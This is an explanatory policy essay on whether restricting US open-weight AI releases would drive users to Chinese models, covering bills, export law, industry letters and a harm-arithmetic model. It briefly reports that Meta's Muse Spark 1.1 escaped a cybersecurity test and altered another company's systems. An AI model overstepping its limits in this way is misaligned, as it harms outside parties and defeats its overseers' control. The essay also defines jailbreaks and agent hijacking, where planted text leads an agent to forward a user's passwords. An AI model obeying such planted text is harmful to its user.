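# Would restricting American open-weight AI models drive users to Chinese ones?

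## Open-weight models and the restrictions proposed for American releases

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and several Chinese companies have released such models. American lawmakers and officials have argued for some years about whether to restrict American releases, because criminals and hostile armies can download the models as easily as startups can. Opponents of restrictions reply that users would switch to Chinese open-weight models, and that those models have weaker safeguards.

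That reply contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first, the substitution premise, is that users denied an American open-weight model would move to a Chinese one. An August 2026 essay in Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, argued that shutting down American open-weight development "would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models." The second claim is that Chinese models are easier to misuse or to turn against their users. Records of downloads and usage can test the first claim but not the second.

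Bills in Congress have made the question pressing. In the first week of December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills, two of them new that week, that would let the federal government block dangerous AI models. Meanwhile, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Open-weight models have also become more capable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months.

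### What a download gives its owner

A language model works by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The code that does this is fairly short. Nearly all of the model's abilities lie in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted gradually during training. The code combines the weights with the incoming text to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying the resulting file of weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy has the model.

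The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers or those of a licensed host. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers, and the company can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT at one end of a spectrum. At the other end are open-source models, whose developers disclose the training data and code along with the weights. Most of the models in this debate fall in between, with public weights and private training data, though people often call them open-source. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* avoids that term because public review generally makes open-source software more secure, whereas public weights let any user remove a model's guardrails.

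A user who has a model's weights can self-host it, which means running it on their own computers or rented ones. They don't need an account with the developer, and the developer can't see what they ask. They can also train the model further, for instance on a company's own documents, and publish the result as a new model, called a derivative. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server has good reason to want these options, and so does someone who wants to keep their questions private. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, but others need specialised hardware, and people who lack it can pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

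A developer can withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights it has published. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because it ran the models itself. If it had published the weights, it could have taken down only its own copy.

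Governments would keep some leverage even then. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that people download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He thinks a ban could push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't use it. That seems right, but a ban seems less likely to stop a determined attacker who saved a copy on the first day.

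The permanence of downloaded weights also affects whether users would switch to Chinese models, because a limit on American releases would apply only to future models. A Llama model that a company downloaded in 2024 would keep working. Users would lose the next generation, and how much that mattered to them would depend on how quickly their current models fell behind.

The argument turns mostly on nine families of models:

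- Llama, from Meta (US), whose first version came out in early 2023. Meta's newer models carry the name Muse.
- gpt-oss, from OpenAI (US), a pair of models released in August 2025 by a company that otherwise sells closed ones.
- Gemma, from Google (US), a range of mostly small models.
- Nemotron, from the chipmaker Nvidia (US).
- Mistral, from the French company of that name. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls it the nearest thing to a leading open-weight lab outside the US and China.
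- Qwen, from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba (China).
- DeepSeek, from the lab of that name (China).
- Kimi, from the startup Moonshot (China).
- GLM, from Z.ai (China).

By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Hedlin's examples were GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

### Safeguards, and the ways around them

Developers protect a model at two levels. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights. For example, developers can train the model to refuse certain requests or keep dangerous material out of its training data. System-level safeguards are filters, monitors and account checks that the host runs outside the model, such as a second program that blocks questions about making nerve agents. A downloaded model includes the model-level safeguards but no system-level ones unless the new host adds them.

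A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The user is the attacker, and the victims are other people. An AI agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf by reading email, browsing or running code. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim of an outsider, who plants text that the agent reads and obeys, such as an instruction in a message to forward the user's passwords.

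Testers report the result of either attack as an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. If the model answers 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts, the rate is 40%. The rate depends heavily on how good the attacks were, so rates from different tests are comparable only if the testers used the same attacks.

The policy argument also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for whichever capable one has safeguards that are easiest to remove, wherever it comes from, and may have no use for a safer American one. A business worried about hijacking wants its safeguards to work, so the quality of the available models could matter a good deal to it.

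### From a test to a ban

"Restricting American releases" can mean several things, and users would lose very different amounts under each.

The mildest restriction is testing before release. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as advanced, based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order's text does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

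The framework that the agencies showed to industry on August 4 covers only closed models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). TechCentral.ie, a technology news site, took the exemption as a likely attempt to keep the United States competitive with China, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition. The exemption may not last. Officials told the companies at the same August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

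MacCarthy wants that extension, and his best example is Meta. The company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a misconfigured cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to test that model less rigorously just because the public would be able to download it. The usual objection is that such tests are pointless, since users can strip a published model's guardrails, in some cases within minutes. He answers that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples). This answer is weaker than he makes it sound, because the developer of a closed model can monitor the fine-tuning it sells and cut a customer off. A better reason to test open weights before publication is that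 publication can't be undone. But a useful test would have to measure what the model can do with its refusals removed.

A month-long test would delay users' access to a model by a month. Few users would probably rebuild their software around a Chinese model because of that, unless the delays became long or unpredictable.

A capability threshold goes further by letting developers publish weights only for models that test below some level of danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, with levels of access between fully open and fully closed. An earlier essay in Just Security also favoured choosing how to release each model according to its risks. Companies already do something like this voluntarily. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta as saying that one recent model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form.

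Three bills now before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from a group of House members. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft with a power to block unsafe models. The bills cover advanced AI in general, but they would affect open-weight models more, because a regulator that discovers a danger late can order a closed model switched off but cannot recall published weights. If the restrictions applied only above a threshold, users would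 keep the smaller American open-weight models and lose the strongest, which compete most directly with the best of Kimi or Qwen.

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill, would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licences for exporting AI systems. Licensing suits goods sent to a known buyer, but anyone, including foreigners, can download a file from a public website, and the developer cannot screen the downloads. A licence requirement with no exception for publication would therefore work as a ban. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* said the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing open weights. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pressed for the bill in November 2024 after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted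 a Llama model for military purposes. The essay replied that the model dated from early 2023 and that China by then had better ones of its own. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, under a new category, ECCN 4E091. The rule exempted any weights that the developer had published, because the Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that this exemption left most open-source AI development outside the system, so the controls applied only to a narrow class of models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

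The strictest option, an outright ban on American open-weight releases, comes up in the debate mainly as something to oppose. Even MacCarthy, who wants to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment, calls banning models simply for being open a terrible idea. The claim that restrictions would drive users to Chinese models is most plausible for a ban, which would deprive users of all future American open-weight models, but this doesn't show that a 30-day test would also drive them away.

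### The law in December 2026

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and the testing framework is voluntary and excludes open models. Congress has passed nothing to change this. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which is much less restrictive than requiring a licence.

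Official policy has favoured openness under both parties. In its 2024 report on open weights, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government monitor the risks and hold off on restrictions. The report's foreign policy chapter, *Geopolitical Considerations*, raises more concerns than that recommendation suggests. It discusses the chance to deepen ties with allies and developing countries, but also the danger that other countries would use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, and it warns that wide availability and restriction could each have unpredictable consequences. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the NTIA and made it federal policy to encourage open models, which it treats as having geostrategic value. Transformer's *Can open-weight models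 ever be safe?* also describes this view in Washington, and notes that governments have left the risks largely unaddressed.

Export law is the least settled part. According to a Lawfare article on biological data, the general export regulations exclude "published" information that is generally available to the public, and weights that anyone can download would seem to qualify. But the June letter to Anthropic showed how quickly the Commerce Department can act against a single company. The letter was an "is informed" notice, by which the department privately tells one firm that it now needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a hosted model's reply to a foreigner is an export. Sending weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export, and weights do not count as "published" until the developer releases them. It is an open question whether a letter received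 the week before a planned release could lawfully stop it. A developer might also invoke the First Amendment, which makes any requirement for a licence to publish hard to justify, but according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unclear whether weights are speech.

### Limits on Chinese models

Much of the 2026 argument has conflated limits on what American developers release with limits on what Americans may do with Chinese models. In a July 2026 industry letter, for example, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other signatories warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models that would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). But according to MacCarthy, the industry's campaign was a response to suggestions from officials who wanted to restrict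 Chinese models, in retaliation for Chinese labs' alleged copying of American ones.

Joseph Hoefer, of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the testing framework is a way for developers to cooperate with the government before release, while the use of Chinese models is a fight over access and procurement that officials are negotiating separately (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that this fight had produced narrower measures but no blanket ban by mid-October.

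Limiting American releases and limiting the use of Chinese models push users in opposite directions. The first removes an alternative to Qwen or Kimi for users everywhere. The second makes switching to Chinese models harder, but only for people subject to American law; a developer in Jakarta could ignore it. MacCarthy would combine the two by requiring any model sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules. Such a rule would give Chinese developers no advantage inside the country, but it might abroad if an American model that failed its assessment stayed unpublished while a comparable Chinese one remained free to download.

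## The argument and the conditions it needs

The strongest form of the argument against restricting American releases starts from the limits of American law, which can stop Meta or OpenAI from publishing a model but can't stop Alibaba or Moonshot. A company in Ohio or Nairobi that needs to run a model on its own computers can't switch to a closed American service. The best free model left to download will probably be Chinese, and its developer will have done less to prevent misuse. The restriction will therefore barely hinder attackers, while ordinary users will move to less safe models and American companies will lose influence over what the world builds on.

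Most advocates have made only part of this argument, and they have disagreed about what the harm would be.

### Who has made it

A trade group made an early version of the argument that joined both claims. In May 2024, the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to vote on the ENFORCE Act, which would have clarified the Commerce Department's power to license AI exports. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed the bill in a letter to the committee's leaders, *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). He warned that delaying or restricting releases would "create an opening for foreign firms" that faced weaker requirements on safety, security and transparency. He did not name China or give evidence for either claim.

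Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a much better-known letter that July, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would fail because China is good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. He expected a world of closed models to leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities missed out. This isn't quite the substitution premise, because Zuckerberg was worried about Chinese access to American models and didn't predict that the startups would turn to Chinese ones.

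By the end of 2024 Chinese labs had strong open models, and the argument changed. The late-2024 essay in Just Security noted that some ranked among the world's top ten on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and that their use was growing in developing countries. Many of those countries can't afford to train a model, so, according to the essay, open models were their only way to get access to the technology. Shortly before the Trump administration took office, Ben Brooks and Michelle Fang argued in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill, that restrictions would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill." Brooks had run public policy for Stability AI, which publishes open models, and Fang worked for the AI computing firm Cerebras.

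Brooks and Fang feared dependence on Chinese models. They expected businesses and governments to build on models that Chinese law requires to follow Communist Party doctrine, and American firms to lose influence. That could happen even if the Chinese models refused every dangerous request, so a jailbreak test would not measure this harm.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a 6,500-word essay on August 10, 2026. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he presented American open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting foreign models and asked Washington to remove the hurdles that American developers face, for instance in getting training data. A year earlier he had written that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to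 open-source’*, 2025), and Meta had since mixed open releases with closed ones. Nolan (2026) suggests that the renewed commitment may partly be an attempt to regain momentum after disappointing models.

### The case for limits

Supporters of the ENFORCE Act mainly wanted to keep American AI away from the Chinese military. Michael McCaul, the bill's sponsor, compared AI to the Manhattan Project in his remarks to the committee, which approved the bill 43–3. *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, added the economic argument that the most advanced systems would soon cost billions of dollars to produce and almost nothing to move across a border. The bill covered only systems that pose a serious risk to national security, such as by making weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. The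 House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) stressed that the bill gave the department a power it was not required to use.

Supporters of the ENFORCE Act also denied that it threatened open models. McCaul told the committee that the department could control closed systems without "affecting open-source models," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). In September 2024, six people from five policy organisations, who described themselves as supporters of open-source AI, gave two reasons for the same view in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024). They pointed out that the department already exempted published technology from export controls, and they predicted that nobody would specialise open-source systems for work such as designing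 bioweapons. The second reason is less convincing now, because a general-purpose model can acquire dangerous skills without anyone specialising it.

Civil-liberties groups also doubted the first reason. The ACLU (2024) and three other organisations noted that the exemption covers software published without restrictions on its further distribution. Developers often release models under licences that limit their use, so the exemption might not cover those models. The groups warned that the bill would let the department "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, and they asked Congress to make the exemption explicit.

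Later statements by the bill's supporters gave opponents more reason to worry. In November 2024, McCaul argued for the bill by citing the Chinese military's use of Llama, an argument that made sense only if the bill covered open-weight models. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose senior vice president had signed the September letter. He welcomed the January 2025 export rule but said there was still work to do "updating export controls to account for open AI models."

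The September letter also responded to the fear of losing markets. It argued that the United States leads in satellites and AI chips, and controls exports of both fairly strictly, while it sold solar and electric-car technology to China with few restrictions and Chinese firms then took over much of that business. The comparison with chips seems to me weaker than it looks, because a customer denied the best American chip had no Chinese chip of similar quality to buy. The two sides disagree about whether people denied an American model would also lack a comparable Chinese one.

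Others would limit only the releases that prove dangerous. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators whose draft bill would let the government block unsafe models also want to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty could discourage open releases even if the government never blocked one, because developers can't control a model after they publish it.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

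The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American models. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It noted that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

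The industry's open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on July 24. Thirty-two companies and organisations signed on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2. Google and OpenAI were not on the original list but joined within days, after their absence was reported in the news.

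The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They wrote that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked the government to expand researchers' access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas."

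Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, summarised this as a warning about driving users to Chinese systems. But the letter never mentions China, and innovation moving overseas is different from users downloading foreign models. The signatories also didn't claim that foreign models have weaker safeguards. The letter is good evidence that much of the industry opposes restrictions, but it gives very little support to either half of the argument.

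Fortune (2026) questioned whether the companies sincerely wanted to keep Chinese models available. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and other signatories build products on them or rent out computers to host them.

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone published the weights. His second fear was that people would use models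 for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, wherever they came from.

Amodei supported three measures:

- The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a lab trains its model on huge numbers of answers from a competitor's.
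- Governments should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejected the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

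The blogger Mike Masnick (2026) objected on Techdirt that Anthropic just wanted to "ban everything that makes them good," and noted that the company had never released an open-weight model. That is a fair reason to examine its proposals closely, and the signatories' proposals deserve the same scrutiny. But mandatory testing is different from a ban, at least if most open models would pass.

One of Amodei's own remarks supports the opponents of restrictions. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board." He thought this was possible because preventing AI-assisted biological attacks is in China's interest too.

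### What has to be true

The claim that a restriction would make the world less safe depends on four premises:

1. The restriction removes models that people use or would have used.
2. Many of the users who lose them choose Chinese models over the other options.
3. Chinese models of similar quality remain available.
4. Those models do more harm per user than the ones they replace.

A law removes a model only if the developer would otherwise have published its weights. Meta kept some of its models closed when no law required it, so a restriction would not have changed who had access to those. People also won't switch to Chinese models because of a restriction if they are content with weights they already have or, under a rule that covers only models above a threshold, with a smaller American model.

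Even if most open-weight downloads are of Chinese models, most displaced users might not choose Chinese models. The people still using American open-weight models could already have downloaded Qwen or Kimi for free, and they chose not to. Some have a strong reason, such as a customer who forbids Chinese software, and would probably avoid Chinese models. Others may have picked the American model because it was slightly faster or better documented, and they would easily switch to a Chinese one. Popularity figures don't show how many users are in each group.

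Whether good Chinese models remain available depends partly on American policy. Amodei expects limits on chips and distillation to slow Chinese labs. If he is right, a user who lost access to an American model in a few years would find a weaker Chinese replacement. Chinese labs could also stop publishing their best weights, though a restriction on American models that gave those labs more users might encourage them to publish more.

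The ACLU's letter cites a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote that the risk of an open model should be measured against closed models or older technologies such as search engines. They called the difference marginal risk. Opponents of restrictions often use this idea to argue that an open model adds little danger, but it also applies to their prediction that a restriction would backfire. To support that prediction, they have to compare the restricted model with everything people would use in its place.

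### The arithmetic

Suppose that a restriction displaces *N* users. A diversion share, *s*, is the fraction of them who move to a particular alternative. Economists use a similar measure in merger cases, to estimate how many customers who left one company would go to the other. People who stop using such models altogether also need a share, so that the shares sum to 1. The number of additional users of Chinese models is then:

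*N* × *s*(Chinese)

This number measures substitution only. To measure safety, let *h* be the average harm per user of the restricted model, and give each destination its own harm per user. Before the restriction, total harm is *N* × *h*. Afterwards, it is *N* times the sum of each destination's share multiplied by its harm. Because *N* appears on both sides, it cancels out, and total harm rises only if:

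*s*(Chinese) × *h*(Chinese) + *s*(older) × *h*(older) + *s*(closed) × *h*(closed) + *s*(stop) × *h*(stop) > *h*

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of the displaced users, 50% move to Chinese models, 20% keep using older American weights, 20% move to closed American services and 10% stop. The harm per user is 1 for both the restricted model and the older weights, 0.3 for closed services and 0 for people who stop. The last three groups contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.26. The restriction therefore backfires only if 0.5 × *h*(Chinese) is more than 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, so Chinese models would have to be more than 1.48 times as harmful per user as the restricted model.

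If half the users switched to Chinese models, total harm would fall by 14% if those models were 1.2 times as harmful as the American ones, and rise by 26% if they were twice as harmful. So even if restrictions drove very large numbers of people to Chinese models, the argument's conclusion about safety could still be false.

The break-even point depends heavily on the shares. These are also invented, with the same harm per user as before:

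| Chinese models | Older American weights | Closed American services | Stop | Chinese models must be more harmful by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.09 |

The fewer users move to Chinese models, the weaker those models' safeguards have to be for the restriction to backfire, ranging from slightly weaker if nearly everyone moves to much weaker if few do.

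Harm per user depends on how often a model complies with harmful requests and how useful its answers are to an attacker, so a jailbreak rate alone doesn't measure it. Suppose a Chinese model complies twice as often as the restricted American one, but its answers are only 0.6 times as useful to an attacker. Its harm per user is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is below the example's break-even factor of 1.48. A less capable substitute can therefore lower total harm even if it refuses almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to older American weights. If their harm per user were 0.5 instead of 1, the break-even factor would rise from 1.48 to 1.68.

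Under a threshold rule, users could also switch to the smaller American models that remain legal. Suppose that 20% of the users in the original example choose one of these instead of a Chinese model, and that its harm per user is 0.6. The share moving to Chinese models then falls to 30%, and the break-even factor rises to about 2.07. This is probably the best reply to the substitution argument for supporters of a threshold, but it assumes that the smaller models are good enough to attract people who wanted a stronger one.

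The calculation leaves out benefits, so a clinic that gives up on AI counts as a reduction in harm even though it may have lost something valuable. The calculation also leaves out the dependence that Brooks and Fang worried about, which might grow faster than the number of users if developers everywhere started building tools around Chinese models.

### Companies, researchers and attackers

An average over all users can mislead because a few might account for most of the harm. It makes more sense to do the calculation separately for different groups and add up the results.

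Companies are mostly potential victims. They worry that an outsider will hijack their AI agent or that the model will give their customers bad answers. Many of them can use a closed service. With invented shares of 0.4 for Chinese models, 0.2 for older weights and 0.4 for closed services, and the harms from the first example, Chinese models would have to be more than 1.7 times as harmful as the restricted model for the restriction to backfire. But a hospital that has to self-host might have only Chinese models and older weights to choose from. If the older weights are as harmful as the restricted model, the restriction backfires for that hospital if the Chinese models are any more harmful. The argument is most convincing for users like this, who need to run the model themselves and would suffer if it were insecure.

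Researchers also often need the weights, to look inside a model or retrain it. Suppose 70% of them move to Chinese models and 30% to older American ones. The restriction again backfires if the Chinese models are even slightly more harmful, but total harm barely changes because researchers studying a model in a laboratory do very little harm. The research they could no longer do matters more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research." If American researchers already rely on Chinese models that much, restricting American releases might change their work less than expected, although they could no longer compare the newest models from both countries.

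Before any restriction, an attacker can download both American and Chinese models and use whichever suits his purpose better. Restricting American models leaves him with a worse tool if he preferred an American model, and changes nothing for him if he preferred a Chinese one. The harm doesn't increase in either case. So the weak safeguards in Chinese models, which opponents of restrictions often emphasise, are a poor reason to think that restricting American models would help well-informed attackers.

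Some misuse is less deliberate. Someone might misuse whatever model is already on his computer, and if his employer has replaced Llama with a Chinese model that refuses less, he may get more help. A restriction could also hurt defenders if they lost a tool that attackers could replace, as the July letter's signatories feared.

Even if a restriction wouldn't help attackers, opponents can argue that it would hinder attackers too little to justify what companies and researchers would lose. Suppose an attacker could do 1 unit of harm with the best American open-weight model and 0.95 with the best Chinese one. Restricting the American model would reduce the harm by only 5%. When the best open-weight models are Chinese, as most were by September 2026, restricting American releases hinders attackers very little. It would hinder them much more if an American company were about to release a model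 well ahead of the Chinese ones.

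## Why companies choose one open model over another

The number of displaced users who would switch to a Chinese model depends on why they chose an American one. Most public evidence about these choices comes from a few large American companies, some of which gave their reasons only after Congress asked.

### Performance and price

DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses two AI models to review changes to its software. The scout flags anything suspicious in a proposed change, and the reviewer checks whether each suspicion is right. DoorDash tested ten set-ups on the same 105 past changes. Its existing pair, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as scout and Opus 4.8 as reviewer, found 504 real problems, including 25 of the 40 critical ones, at $3.91 per change. Replacing Sonnet with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cut the cost by 40%, to $2.35. The new pair found only 396 problems, but they included 29 of the critical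 ones.

Kimi K2.6 paired with Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 did best, finding 537 problems for $3.81 per change. On July 6, 2026, DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang announced that the company was sending simpler review work to Kimi, a Chinese model, and harder work to Fable 5, an American one, as ComplexDiscovery reported. None of the ten set-ups included an American open-weight model, so the test doesn't show how gpt-oss or Nemotron would have done.

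Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculates what each model costs per task on a standard set of tasks. These were some of its figures on July 17, 2026:

| Model | Developer's country | Type | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | open-weight | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | closed | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | closed | $0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | closed | $0.31 |
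| GLM-5.2 | China | open-weight | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | China | open-weight | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | closed | $1.04 |
| Opus 4.8 | US | closed | $1.80 |
| Fable 5 | US | closed | $2.75 |

DeepSeek's model cost a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.8, which helps explain why so many companies are interested in Chinese models. But three American closed models cost no more than GLM-5.2, and Artificial Analysis noted that all three had appeared within about a week. Kimi K3 was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. Which model is cheaper also depends on how much effort it puts into each answer. In a later Artificial Analysis comparison, *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Sol cost $0.26 per task at its cheapest setting and Kimi K3 cost $1.15 at its cheapest. A company that only wants to save money therefore has American options, as long as it doesn't need the weights. The table doesn't show what an American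 open-weight model would have cost on the same tasks, which is the comparison that matters most for judging whether restrictions would drive users to Chinese models.

A company that self-hosts has different costs, because it pays for computers whether or not they are busy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would fill 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, while GLM-5.2's would fit on ten. Running either model would take more memory than the weights alone. Many companies want a far smaller model, which gives an advantage to developers that offer a range of sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, ran from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion, so a customer could start with a model that fits on a phone and move to a larger one without changing developers.

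For routine work, the strongest model may not be worth paying for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open-weight models can complete tasks of a given length about four months after closed ones can. It concluded that either kind would do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Summarising a customer's phone call is well within that limit, so companies will probably choose a model for such work based on price and convenience.

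### Licences and control

A licence sets out what a company may do with downloaded weights. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba used for Qwen3, is nearly as permissive, but it also requires users to mark the files they have changed. It expressly grants them rights to any patents the contributors hold in the work.

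Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 has more conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who distributes a derivative must display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Users must also follow a policy that forbids uses such as military work and operating critical infrastructure. Meta did not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the European Union.

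Llama's 700-million-user limit affects only a handful of the largest technology companies. Its naming rule probably matters more to a startup that wants to sell a model under its own brand, and its list of forbidden uses would worry an electricity company's lawyers. These are reasons to prefer Qwen to Llama, but they have little to do with which country a model comes from. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, while Moonshot published K3 under its own Kimi K3 License, according to HaystackID. Some newer Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

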